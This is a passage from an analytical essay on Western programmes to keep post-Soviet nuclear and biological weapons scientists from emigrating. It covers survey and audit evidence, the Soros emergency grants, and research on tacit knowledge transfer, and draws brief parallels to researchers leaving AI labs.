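A more serious difficulty is that the grants were not awarded at random. To win one, a scientist had to write a good proposal and often had to find a Western collaborator. Someone who could do that may have preferred the United States to North Korea even before receiving any money. Ball partly answered this by showing that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. The gap is therefore probably not just a difference between successful and unsuccessful scientists, but it could still reflect differences in contacts or in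 attitude to the West. Rejected applicants would have been a fairer comparison group, since they had also wanted Western money. In the lecture, Ball grouped them with scientists who never applied, and only about 70 had been rejected, too few for a precise estimate.

Scientists could also tell an interviewer that they would consider a job without intending to take one. Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He was hardly neutral, but if he was right, willingness was far more common than defection. That also weakens the case that the programmes prevented defections. By the end of 2000 all donors together had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, between a quarter and two thirds of the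 total. Thousands of others had received nothing, and few of them seem to have sold anything either. Family ties, the security services and a shortage of actual job offers must have kept many people at home.

The survey also missed the group that mattered most to the donors, the people who designed Russia's nuclear weapons, because the atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. In 1995, 63 percent of the experts on ISTC projects had a nuclear weapons background. The finding that weapons experience made no difference applies only to people from other institutes whose work could be relevant to weapons.

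The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, and Ball's employer, Livermore, managed some of the Energy Department's projects. These ties are no reason to dismiss the result, but a second survey from someone else would have helped. The White House budget office rated the State Department's programme "Moderately Effective" in 2004, and its review, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, suggested regular surveys of the scientists' attitudes. Interviewing the same people before and after they got a grant would have settled much of the argument. The survey makes it fairly likely that grants reduced the temptation to leave, but by less than the raw gap of 13 points.

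### Who was getting the money

In December 2007 GAO published an audit of Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The auditors had complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Participants had to declare their weapons experience on a form to be paid, and 54 percent claimed none. This group received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The Energy Department's own guidance required at least 60 percent of each team to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

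The department did not always know whom it was paying. A project to find useful biological compounds listed 27 people in its proposal but paid 152. Another, which developed straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom had been on the list the department reviewed.

The 54 percent figure may be somewhat too high. Staff at the American laboratories told the auditors that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds, and that scientists on one project were under orders not to discuss their weapons work. GAO was not convinced, because the project's leader and some of his colleagues had been free to declare theirs. Still, some participants who had done secret weapons work must have reported that they had not. The auditors also chose projects by judgement rather than at random, so the share across the whole programme could be different.

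Secrecy cannot explain why 972 of the 6,453 participants were born in 1970 or later, which made them 21 at most when the Soviet Union ended. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO contacted said the programme helped them recruit and keep young scientists. American money meant to stop Soviet-era weapons scientists from leaving was therefore helping weapons institutes hire new scientists. Many officials did worry about losing staff, but to the United States and Western Europe.

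Senior officials at Livermore defended paying young scientists, arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. The argument has some merit, because a young physicist who works beside a bomb designer will pick up tacit knowledge. But it would also justify paying every later generation. A Los Alamos representative wanted to include scientists born in 1980 or later to create opportunities for the third and fourth generations.

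The job figures were also poorly supported. One institute had reported 350 new jobs, but its officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. An official at an American company had calculated his jobs figure by dividing the company's spending in Russia and Ukraine by an average engineer's salary. Late wages were the problem that redirection was supposed to solve in the 1990s, but scientists told GAO that they regularly waited three months to a year to be paid for finished work.

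The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations and said that many changes were already under way. It refused to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying that earlier reviews had already found that it was. GAO replied that those reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered all of the department's work with weapons scientists, and that a companion programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities had since been cancelled. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency had told the auditors that the country's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk.

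GAO's argument is stronger than the department's. The department itself thought that the danger of a mass departure had passed and that the remaining worry was a foreign government recruiting particular people. Guarding against that would take a short list of carefully checked names. But the department aimed to support 17,000 scientists a year by 2015, a number it had derived from a 1991 estimate.

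### Iraq and Libya

In 2004 the Energy Department extended its programme to Iraq, which the United States had invaded the year before, and to Libya, which had just promised to give up its weapons programmes. A senior official told GAO that the extension was a way to keep the programme relevant. Congress had given no clear mandate for the extension, and the department suspended parts of its own guidance for the new countries.

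One of the suspended rules let the American laboratories keep no more than 35 percent of the money for managing projects in the former Soviet Union. In Libya, they had spent 97 percent on managing projects by May 2007. A new programme in an unfamiliar country needs planning and travel before it can pay anyone, but this one was already about three years old. GAO recommended that the department ask Congress for explicit permission before doing more outside the former Soviet Union.

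The Soviet model depended on conditions that Iraq lacked. Russia's ministries and institutes were desperately poor, but they still existed and could certify who had worked on weapons, provide a laboratory and receive an inspector. In Iraq, the invasion had removed the government, and the fighting that followed made even routine site visits dangerous. A dissolved AI lab would pose a milder form of the same problem, because no employer would be left to say which of its former staff knew what.

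### Russia and the United States leave

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC on 11 August 2010. The centre closed its Moscow office after 15 July 2015 and moved its secretariat to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. It handed the documents on its Russian work to two archives in Russia. Money was probably a large part of the reason Russia withdrew, as it was when Russia stopped accepting American help with its missiles. A deputy head of the atomic energy agency had said in 2006 that Russia no longer needed assistance and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security. Complaints about foreigners in secret laboratories had also persisted.

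The United States left the Kyiv centre in 2026. In a memorandum of 7 January, President Trump ordered government agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations as soon as possible. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the STCU but not the ISTC. American payments to the STCU were to stop completely. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, reported that these payments had long made up a significant part of the centre's budget. In the Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*, two anonymous senior Western officials described the withdrawal as a tangible risk.

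Little has come out since then about what the centre has had to cut. Some of its work already had other funding. The European Union paid for it to train medical staff in Baku, Azerbaijan, in September 2025 to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). The centre has organised similar training in Moldova, Albania and several other countries, according to Science Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations*. A scientist who was 35 when the Soviet Union broke up turned 70 in 2026, and this training, though useful, has little to do with keeping Soviet bomb designers at home.

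## Emergency grants and emigration in post-Soviet science

Ball and Gerber's survey left open whether Western money kept scientists at home, because the scientists who won grants differed from those who didn't. The emergency grants that George Soros paid in 1993, before the Moscow science centre opened, provide a better test. Any scientist who met a simple rule could get a grant, so an economist could later compare those who barely met the rule with those who barely missed it.

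### Three articles and five hundred dollars

Two physicists, Lev Okun and Mikhail Voloshin, thought of a rescue fund for Soviet science during the coup of August 1991. President François Mitterrand of France took up the idea and proposed a fund of about $150 million. By January 1993 the organisers had paid out nothing and expected to start with about a quarter of that sum, according to Physics Today's *Soros Fund Launches 'Noah's Ark' with $100 Million for Science in FSU*. George Soros had announced on 9 December 1992 that he would spend $100 million of his own money over two years through a new International Science Foundation. A senior physicist in Russia then earned at most about $12 a month, less than a bus driver.

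The American Physical Society already ran a much smaller scheme. Its reviewers had expected to hear from young scientists, but most of the 5,000 applications came from established researchers in dire need. Reviewing that many proposals takes time, and Soros wanted the first grants to go out at once, so his foundation counted publications instead. Applicants had to have published three articles since 1988 in international journals or in any of about a hundred listed Soviet ones. They also had to sign a statement that in 1992 they had worked abroad for no more than three months and earned no more than $1,000, and that they would spend most of 1993 on research. Every applicant who qualified received $500 in cash, and nobody checked afterwards what they did with it.

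The foundation paid the grants about four months after announcing them. In *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ina Ganguli (2017) puts the number of recipients at over 28,000, up from 26,000 in her earlier draft. Each received $500, for a total of about $14 million. She estimates that $500 was roughly a year's salary for a scientist. It may have been more than that, since a household survey put the average Russian wage in 1993 at about $26 a month. Many recipients told her they had spent the money on living costs. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant gave "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science".

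### Either side of the line

Scientists with three recent articles are probably more able and more committed than scientists with two, so comparing those groups would overstate the grant's effect. Ganguli (2011), in a draft of *Saving Soviet Science*, used a narrower comparison. Suppose that two Moscow physicists of about the same age each published two articles in 1992, and that one had published her previous article in 1988 and the other in 1987. Only the first had three articles inside the eligibility window and could claim $500. Neither could have known, when she published the earlier article, that its date would matter.

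Ganguli used a regression discontinuity design. She took 2,602 scientists whose third most recent article as of 1993 appeared between 1983 and 1991, and tested whether their later careers differed sharply on either side of a 1988 cutoff. Scientists just above the cutoff resembled those just below it on the measures she could check, such as career length and earlier publications.

Many eligible scientists never applied, however. Of those just above the line, 26 percent had received the grant, as had 11 percent of those just below it, who should have been ineligible. The foundation's original applications no longer exist, so Ganguli rebuilt the publication counts from a database and matched names transliterated from Russian, and some matches were wrong. Being above the line therefore raised the chance of a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Any effect of the line on later careers must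 come from these additional grants, so she divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by about 0.15 to estimate the effect of receiving a grant.

The draft gives the following estimates. An effect of at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be chance.

| Outcome | Scientists just below the line | Estimated effect of the $500 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
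| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points | 11 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 |
| Emigrated, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points | 7 |
| The same, Moscow only | – | −32 points | 9 |
| The same, outside Moscow | – | +4 points | 14 |

The published paper keeps the draft's main conclusions. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists at the margin, led more of them to stay in science and had effects that lasted for years. Ganguli calculated in the draft that each extra article cost Soros about $100.

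These estimates are uncertain. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 percent of the scientists just above the line published something, compared with 49.5 percent of those just below. The gap is about six percentage points, or some 32 of the 543 scientists on the eligible side. Dividing the gap by 0.15 raises it to 40 points and magnifies any error in it by the same factor. Comparing the two groups without this division puts the effect of eligibility on publishing at any time after 1993 at 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the effect could easily be due to chance. The standard errors in the table may also be too small, because Ganguli calculated them by grouping scientists by the year of that third article, and there were only nine such years.

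Her checks support the result. She tested a false cutoff at four articles, where scientists on both sides were eligible, and found no jump in grants or later output. She also repeated the comparison for a window ten years earlier, when no grants were available, and again found no rise. It seems safe to conclude that the grants helped scientists at the margin of eligibility continue publishing, but it is much less certain whether they raised the share still active by 41 percentage points or by 10.

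The effect also depended on where the scientist lived. Outside Moscow, the grant raised the share still publishing in 1994–97 by an estimated 38 percentage points (standard error 13). In Moscow, it had no measurable effect on staying in science in either period. Ganguli expected this because Moscow had better-paid jobs outside science, more foreign donors and high living costs. A provincial scientist with $500 and no other offer could wait for conditions to improve.

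### The grant that may have helped people leave

Across all scientists, the grant's estimated effect on emigration isn't reliably different from zero, but in Moscow the grant seems to have reduced emigration. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) repeats the Moscow finding in its summary of the published paper. Ganguli suggests that the effect appeared there because Moscow had the embassies and the main international airport, so more of its scientists could have left.

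The grants plausibly reduced emigration from Moscow, but the estimated reduction of 32 percentage points is hard to believe. For it to be right, at least 32 percent of the recipients there would have had to emigrate without the money. Across all cities, only 10.0 percent of the scientists just below the line who kept publishing emigrated, and the rate above the line was almost the same, at 9.3 percent. The Moscow result is better evidence that small grants can delay some departures than of how many they delay.

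The foundation gave a second grant to the strongest applicants, about 2,000 team leaders chosen using a score based on the journals they had published in. Each received another $1,000 to share with their team. A leader could name up to four colleagues to receive at most $300 each, but could not name bosses or close relatives. Ganguli matched 1,027 of these leaders with 1,027 similar scientists who had received only the $500. Among those still publishing after 1993, 21.2 percent of the team leaders emigrated, compared with 15.5 percent of the others. She estimates the difference at 5.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

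That is the opposite of what a donor worried about emigration would want. Ganguli suggests that the money kept the laboratory productive for a few years, which kept its leader attractive to foreign employers. The leaders' junior co-authors were 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing in 1994–97, though not later. But the team leaders also had higher scores than the scientists she matched them with, and more citations before 1993 (an average of 233, against 207). Foreign employers would have noticed the same strengths as the foundation did, so some of the difference probably comes from who won the grants rather than from the money.

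The team grant result is more worrying for anyone trying to keep experts in place, even though its evidence is weaker, because the team leaders are closer to the people a foreign government would want to recruit. They had published about 35 articles by 1993, while the scientists near the $500 line had published about four from 1978 to 1986.

George Soros always saw the International Science Foundation as a stop-gap until others provided permanent support, and he cut it back about three years after founding it. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with longer-lasting grants.

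### Leaving the country and leaving the field

Many scientists stayed in Russia in the 1990s but stopped doing science, a group that newspaper coverage of brain drain overlooked. Leonid Yurganov of St Petersburg, who measured carbon monoxide in the air partly on Soros money, spent some of his time at home translating for other scientists, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Brain Drain Saps Former Soviet Union Scientists*. Giving up research entirely was common. Between 1991 and 1993, according to Russian government estimates cited by Ganguli, the number of researchers fell by 35 percent in higher education and 31 percent in industrial science, but by only 6.5 percent in the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place.

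Emigration was smaller, though nobody knows by how much. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, calls the estimates so varied that they are almost meaningless. One of the firmer figures comes from the American census of 2000. It suggests that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States during the 1990s, as Ganguli (2014) reports in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*

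Leaving science and leaving the country have very different consequences for containment. A bomb designer who becomes a shopkeeper in Chelyabinsk gradually loses his skill, though he could still sell what he remembers. If he moves to a laboratory abroad, he takes his knowledge with him and keeps it current. Soros treated both kinds of departure as losses because he wanted to save science. A donor who cares only about proliferation might be content with the shopkeeper, provided he earns enough not to be tempted to sell what he knows.

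Ganguli's measures reflect Soros's aim. She counts anyone who publishes as staying in science, including a physicist who moved to Boston and writes papers there, but not a colleague in Novosibirsk who went into business. Her success rate for keeping people "in science" is therefore weak evidence of whether their knowledge stayed in their home country.

### The mathematicians who went to America

The fullest account of who emigrated covers mathematics, where the American Mathematical Society has assigned every published author a unique number. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses the society's records to identify 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse. Of these, 1,051 (about 9 percent) emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States.

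Those 336 mathematicians were among the best. Before 1992 they had published on average ten more papers than those who stayed and three more than those who emigrated to other countries. Between 1992 and 2008 they each published about 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. The pattern holds across the sciences. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* followed more than 15,000 Russian scientists and found that the emigrants were younger, more productive and more often men. Her earlier work found that they were also more likely to come from Moscow and to have already written a paper with a foreign colleague. When 9 percent of researchers emigrate, a field can therefore lose much more than 9 percent of its ability.

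The arrival of Soviet mathematicians hurt the careers of some American mathematicians. The Soviet Union had kept its mathematicians largely isolated since the 1930s, and the two countries had specialised in different fields. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for each American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. This let Borjas and Doran compare American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet strengths with those whose work did not. After 1992, the first group published less than its earlier record would predict. Its members produced fewer outstanding papers, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so total American output in mathematics neither shrank nor clearly grew.

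Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for a limited number of university posts and for readers' attention. A rich country can take in the leading experts of a collapsed one, but its own experts may be worse off as a result and are likely to object.

The departures also affected the mathematicians who stayed. To separate the effect of losing colleagues from a department's other problems, Borjas and Doran (2014), in *Which Peers Matter?*, used the fact that Jewish mathematicians had a stronger reason to leave after decades of Soviet antisemitism. When 10 percent of the people working on the same topics left, the remaining mathematicians published about 7 percent more, apparently because they had fewer rivals. Losing an ordinary co-author made no consistent difference. But among the 5 percent of mathematicians with the most distinguished co-authors, output fell by 8 percent for every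 10 percent of their co-authors who emigrated.

If tacit knowledge exists mainly within a few close collaborations, the departure of two or three leading people can damage a group out of proportion to their number. Someone who then hires the rest of the team gets less of that knowledge than they expected.

### What the emigrants brought with them

Borjas and Doran quote a 1990 newspaper report about the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who he thought might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, was able to help because Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. Governments feared this kind of transfer when it involved weapons knowledge, but in this case it was welcome.

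Ganguli tried to measure how often emigrating scientists brought ideas to their new colleagues. She identified 809 Russian scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002 and collected the papers they had published in the 1980s. For each paper, she looked for a similar one with a similar citation history by someone who had not moved. She then compared how often American researchers cited the two papers before and after the emigrant arrived, excluding citations by the emigrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author. If the emigrants brought ideas with them, their new colleagues should have started citing their old papers more than the matching ones.

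They did, but the increase was small and lasted only a few years. It was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. A later version of the study found the effect mainly in papers that had already been widely cited, and more in papers that Americans could have read all along in translated or international journals. Ganguli takes this as a sign that people pass on tacit knowledge face to face. More modestly, it also suggests that the emigrants got their colleagues to read work that was already available to them.

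The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990, and the share that went to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose to about 40 percent above its earlier trend. Emigration probably explains only part of the increase, because telephone calls, visits and conferences became easier at the same time.

Citations are a poor measure of how secrets spread, though. Showing a colleague how to make a piece of equipment work doesn't produce a citation, and nobody cites a classified report in an open journal. The small effect Ganguli found is best read as a minimum for how much knowledge moves with a person.

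Emigration also seems to have weakened the training of new scientists. Ganguli (2013), in *Scientific brain drain and human capital formation*, compared Russian regions and fields of science and found that where more scientists had left, fewer people started or completed doctorates. She suggests that students may have lacked supervisors, or followed the emigrants and taken their degrees abroad. The comparison can't show that the departures caused this, since a region in deep trouble would lose both professors and students. But if departures did reduce training, they made the home country less able to rebuild the expertise it had lost to other countries.

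### Why bomb designers and AI researchers may differ

The Soros grants are good evidence that a small payment can keep specialists at work when they have few other ways to earn a living. They worked largely because they were quick and simple. The foundation used a journal index to determine who qualified, so it did not need employers to certify anyone.

Money has much less effect on emigration where salaries are adequate. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite a study of Canada's research chairs, the country's main scheme for attracting and keeping leading scientists, which found that nominating people for a chair had no effect on whether they stayed. *Money to move* (2020), a study of Swiss scientists, used a cutoff much like the one in the Soros study and found that grants for research abroad led to long stays there but did not increase permanent emigration. Unlike the Swiss scientists, the Russian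 team leaders had no good system to come back to, which may be why help with their research was followed by more departures.

The scientists in these studies were mostly basic researchers who published openly. Warhead designers could publish little of their work, so the three-article rule would have excluded many of them, and they would also have been missing from the databases that Ganguli and others used. Scientists who emigrated and kept publishing appear to have gone mostly to rich democracies, and Ganguli names the United States, Israel and Europe. But a physicist who joined a secret programme in Iran would have stopped appearing in journals and been counted among those who had left science. Schweitzer judged that few weapons scientists sold their secrets, so there were probably few such people, but the publication data cannot confirm this.

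The grant had no measurable effect on whether the Moscow scientists stayed in the field, and AI researchers have even more alternatives than they did. Paying 500 AI researchers $2 million each for a year would cost $1 billion, whereas Soros's grants reached 28,000 people for $14 million.

AI researchers also don't have to emigrate to spread what they know. A researcher can take an algorithmic insight to a competitor in the same city, and a study that looks for foreign addresses on journal articles would not detect the move. A publication count wouldn't identify the right people either, because the most valuable insights are unpublished. To use a rule as simple as Soros's, a fund would need a list of who had worked on the lab's main training runs, and the lab would have to compile it while it still had the staff to do so.

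If open-weight models keep catching up within months, a payment from the fund might need to retain people for only about half a year. But it would have to arrive within days, because a rival can make an offer that quickly. The four months Soros took, though remarkably quick for 1993, would be far too slow.

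## Soviet bioweapons specialists and knowledge that is hard to transfer

Biological weapons are a good case for studying how much a specialist who joined a secret weapons programme could do for a new employer, which publication records can't show. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can lock up, but a biological programme mostly uses equipment that drug companies also buy, so its scarcest resource is people who know how to use it. The Soviet Union had trained more of these people than any other country, and after 1991 Russia largely stopped paying them.

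### A weapons programme with a civilian name

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. A year later it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation. It officially belonged to the microbiology industry, and its roughly 40 research and production sites did some civilian work. But *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) explains that the defence ministry funded Biopreparat and a lieutenant general headed it. Military institutes, the agriculture ministry and the Academy of Sciences ran other parts of the programme.

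Estimates of the Soviet bioweapons workforce range from 60,000 to 70,000, probably a little more than the nuclear complex employed. In *Toxic Archipelago*, Smithson (1999) puts it at roughly 65,000, including 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom 9,000 were key scientists and engineers. Secrecy kept many of them from knowing what the programme as a whole was doing. One institute director told her he had worked there for about two years before he realised his research was for weapons.

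President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992 and ordered it to stop. By Smithson's figures, six biological institutes had 9,580 staff in total in 1990 and 4,720 in 1999. Some scientists who stayed earned as little as $25 to $50 a month and were often paid late. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), some directors dismissed junior staff to keep their best scientists together. Engineers who left reportedly found work at biotechnology companies around Moscow, while scientists went into banking or computing.

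### Offers from Tehran

Iran was the most active recruiter. In December 1998 the New York Times reported that it had offered former weapons biologists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova up to $5,000 a month, about fifty times their normal pay. Iranian delegations visiting the institutes usually talked about scientific exchanges or trade, but two scientists said they had been explicitly invited to help develop biological weapons. Most of those approached refused, but the scientists interviewed knew of at least five colleagues who had gone to Iran.

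Five is a minimum, based on what colleagues knew and were willing to tell a reporter. When Smithson asked in Moscow and Washington, an institute director and more than one American official told her the newspaper was right, though some experts thought the stories exaggerated. She also heard of scientists from a Moscow epidemiology institute who had spent a year in Iran in 1994. Other biologists remembered colleagues who had gone there to teach or do AIDS research, one of whom had since returned, and were convinced that these colleagues hadn't realised Iran wanted them for weapons work. An Iranian opposition group claimed that several more Russians were working in Iran on one-year contracts, but it had an obvious motive for accusing the government.

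About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated by 1995, according to Andy Weber, a diplomat who was working at the Pentagon when he gave the figure. As far as anyone could tell, most went to the United States and Europe, but nobody could say how many had gone to countries that worried Washington. The 300 were around 3 percent of Biopreparat's scientists and engineers, compared with the 9 percent of Soviet mathematicians who left over a longer period. Shalkovskyi (2002), in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon in the Field of Development*, reviewed the published reports and concluded that the loss of chemical and biological weapons experts had occurred "to a very limited degree", although Iran and Syria had hired some.

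Soviet bioweapons expertise may also have had fewer buyers than Western governments assumed. Igor Domaradskij, a founder of Biopreparat, was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The following year he offered them to the president of Kalmykia, a small republic in southern Russia. By his own account, neither replied.

### Why one scientist could carry so little

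Even the specialists who did leave may have been less useful than their employers hoped. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two American researchers who interviewed former weapons scientists together, have made the fullest case for this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on things nobody can buy, such as how the work is organised.

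In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley starts her argument from the gap between civilian and military expertise. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed Vector, a new virology centre in Siberia, with some of the country's leading virologists. She says they needed about five years to learn the work, even though weapons scientists from another Soviet site trained them. American veterans, whose programme had started with no experienced teachers, told her they had taken about two decades.

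She then distinguishes personal knowledge, which one scientist has, from communal knowledge, which a team has only collectively. Researchers, production engineers, testers and others work on a weapon in turn, and each group learns by trial and error how to work with the next. Much of what they learn is tacit, so they can't simply write it down for a successor. A scientist who emigrates takes only part of this knowledge, because the colleagues who have the rest stay behind.

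Knowledge transfer also depends on good management, which secrecy makes harder. Many Soviet institutes kept their scientists from sharing know-how even with colleagues in the same building, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book. Some scientists invented results because they feared punishment for slow progress. An emigrant from one of these institutes might have known less about the programme than his job title suggested. A new employer that also needed secrecy would tend to restrict sharing in the same way.

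### Four years to move to Stepnogorsk

The main example is the former production plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, which Vogel studied in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* to examine what weapons work had required. She concluded that money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough, because the work depended on skills that workers had built up through experience.

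Biopreparat began building the Stepnogorsk plant in 1982, behind a civilian biotechnology factory called Progress. The plant was to continue work from a military institute in Sverdlovsk, where an accident in 1979 had killed some 70 people and forced the authorities to cut back. Conditions for the transfer were about as good as they could be. The same directorate of the defence ministry supervised both sites, and core specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987. More specialists and the plant's deputy director came from another military institute, in Kirov. Stepnogorsk could also recruit some of the best young biotechnologists in Russia and arrange courses for them at leading institutes. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. With this help, the research team finished its main weapon in 1988, four years after the first specialists and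 equipment arrived.

Those four years probably overstate how hard the move itself was, because the team was developing the weapon further as well as repeating Sverdlovsk's work, and some of that would have taken time anywhere. But Soviet and American attempts to move weapons work between sites or teams commonly led to long delays, repeated failures and high costs, according to Philip Egert's review in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

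Stepnogorsk eventually succeeded, so the knowledge could be transferred, but the transfer required a group of experienced people, their equipment, a generous budget and several years. A single emigrant in Tehran would have had a salary and perhaps a laboratory, but would have had to train everyone else.

### Ken Alibek's warning

Kanatjan Alibekov directed the Stepnogorsk plant from the end of 1983 and later became Biopreparat's deputy director for science. He left for the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he drew nearly the opposite lesson from his career, arguing that a former Biopreparat scientist would be a bargain for any government that wanted biological weapons, because one such person could save it months or years of research.

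Many American officials agreed. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that he was especially worried about bioweapons specialists because their skills had no civilian use. President Clinton and Senator Lugar gave similar warnings at the end of the decade. As late as 2013, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that people with the expertise to design and use such weapons moved easily around the global economy. Vogel quotes him in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* and argues that officials pay too much attention to materials and documents and too little to know-how and teamwork.

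Alibek's claim requires only that one emigrant could save a programme a lot of time, not that one could build a weapon, and some of the sceptics' evidence supports him. The virologists at Vector needed five years with experienced teachers, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they would have needed much longer without them. A few Soviet emigrants could have been such teachers for Iran. Senior managers would have been even more valuable, because they were among the few who had seen how the parts of the programme fitted together.

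The officials in charge weren't always reliable either. General Anatolii Kuntsevich chaired the committee that was supposed to bring Russia's chemical and biological complexes into line with the treaties. Yeltsin dismissed him in April 1994 after it emerged, according to Smithson, that he had agreed to sell equipment and chemicals to a laboratory in Syria.

Experts sometimes underestimate how much they depend on their colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, and he said of course it could. She then asked him to go through the stages one by one. At each he thought of something else the group would need to know or someone else it would have to recruit, and by the end he conceded it wasn't so simple. American bioweapons veterans changed their minds in the same way.

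### What the record can settle

There is no public evidence that any country obtained a working biological weapon by hiring Soviet specialists. London's Sunday Times reported in 1995 that Russian experts had enabled Iran to go straight from basic research to production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only two states that have ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union, so she evidently doesn't believe Iran succeeded.

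But her count can include only the programmes that outsiders know about. Western governments didn't learn the full size of the Soviet programme, with its 65,000 employees, until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Half a dozen Russians in a laboratory in Tehran would be far easier to hide. Scientists could also help a foreign programme without leaving home, by advising it over email or fax or selling it documents, and nobody has a count of such arrangements. If Vogel is right, documents alone would have been of limited use, but a buyer who could also telephone the person who wrote them would have been better off.

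The record supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the narrower point that a lone specialist was very unlikely to reproduce a weapon. It offers much less evidence on whether a few specialists could speed up a programme that already had competent biologists, because so few are known to have tried. Paying to keep the specialists at home may still have been worthwhile as insurance, even if most could have done little harm.

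How the donors spent the money is more questionable. The Moscow science centre had 1,055 biologists on its grants by early 1999, and Western programmes often paid former weapons scientists to work at their old institutes with their old colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that in the early 2000s she had thought this was the right policy. After studying particular institutes, she decided that it suited places where the important knowledge was personal. Where the knowledge was communal, she concluded, the grants kept a weapons team's skills fresh, leaving it ready to emigrate together or to restart the programme if Russia wanted it back. A State Department official defended the grants, arguing that Russia was going to study dangerous diseases anyway and that joint projects let American scientists into laboratories that had once been top secret.

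### Person, team or organisation

The dispute suggests testing any expertise that a government wants to contain by asking whether one person could still use it at a new employer. If not, the next question is whether a team that moved together could use it, or whether it depends on the original organisation.

Sometimes one person is enough to pass on a skill that is hard to transfer. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the numbers. They hung the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread by running it behind his ear or under his nose. Western scientists had used animal fat. The British then practised for about a year and matched the Soviet results.

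Stepnogorsk is closer to the second case, since the transfer worked once enough people had moved. A foreign state that hired a whole group would have been much more worrying than one that hired the same number of people who had never worked together. Forty scientists from a genetics institute in Novosibirsk reportedly left for a single employer, but that employer was a pharmaceutical company in Brazil.

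In one extreme case, a Belgian researcher mastered a delicate technique during about a year in a New York laboratory but couldn't repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. When knowledge depends that much on its surroundings, closing the laboratory largely contains it.

AI labs probably have all these kinds of knowledge. One person can take an algorithmic insight that fits into a few sentences to another lab, so breaking up the team will not contain it. Transferring the skill of keeping a huge training run going is more likely to require several people who have done it together, but AI researchers sometimes change labs in groups. The knowledge should depend less on the original organisation than it does in biology, because the same software on the same chips behaves much the same way in another building. Much of a lab's routine also exists as code and logs, which a departing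 employee or a thief can copy.

Running a finished model takes far less of its makers' skill than building its successor, so Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applies only to building the successor.

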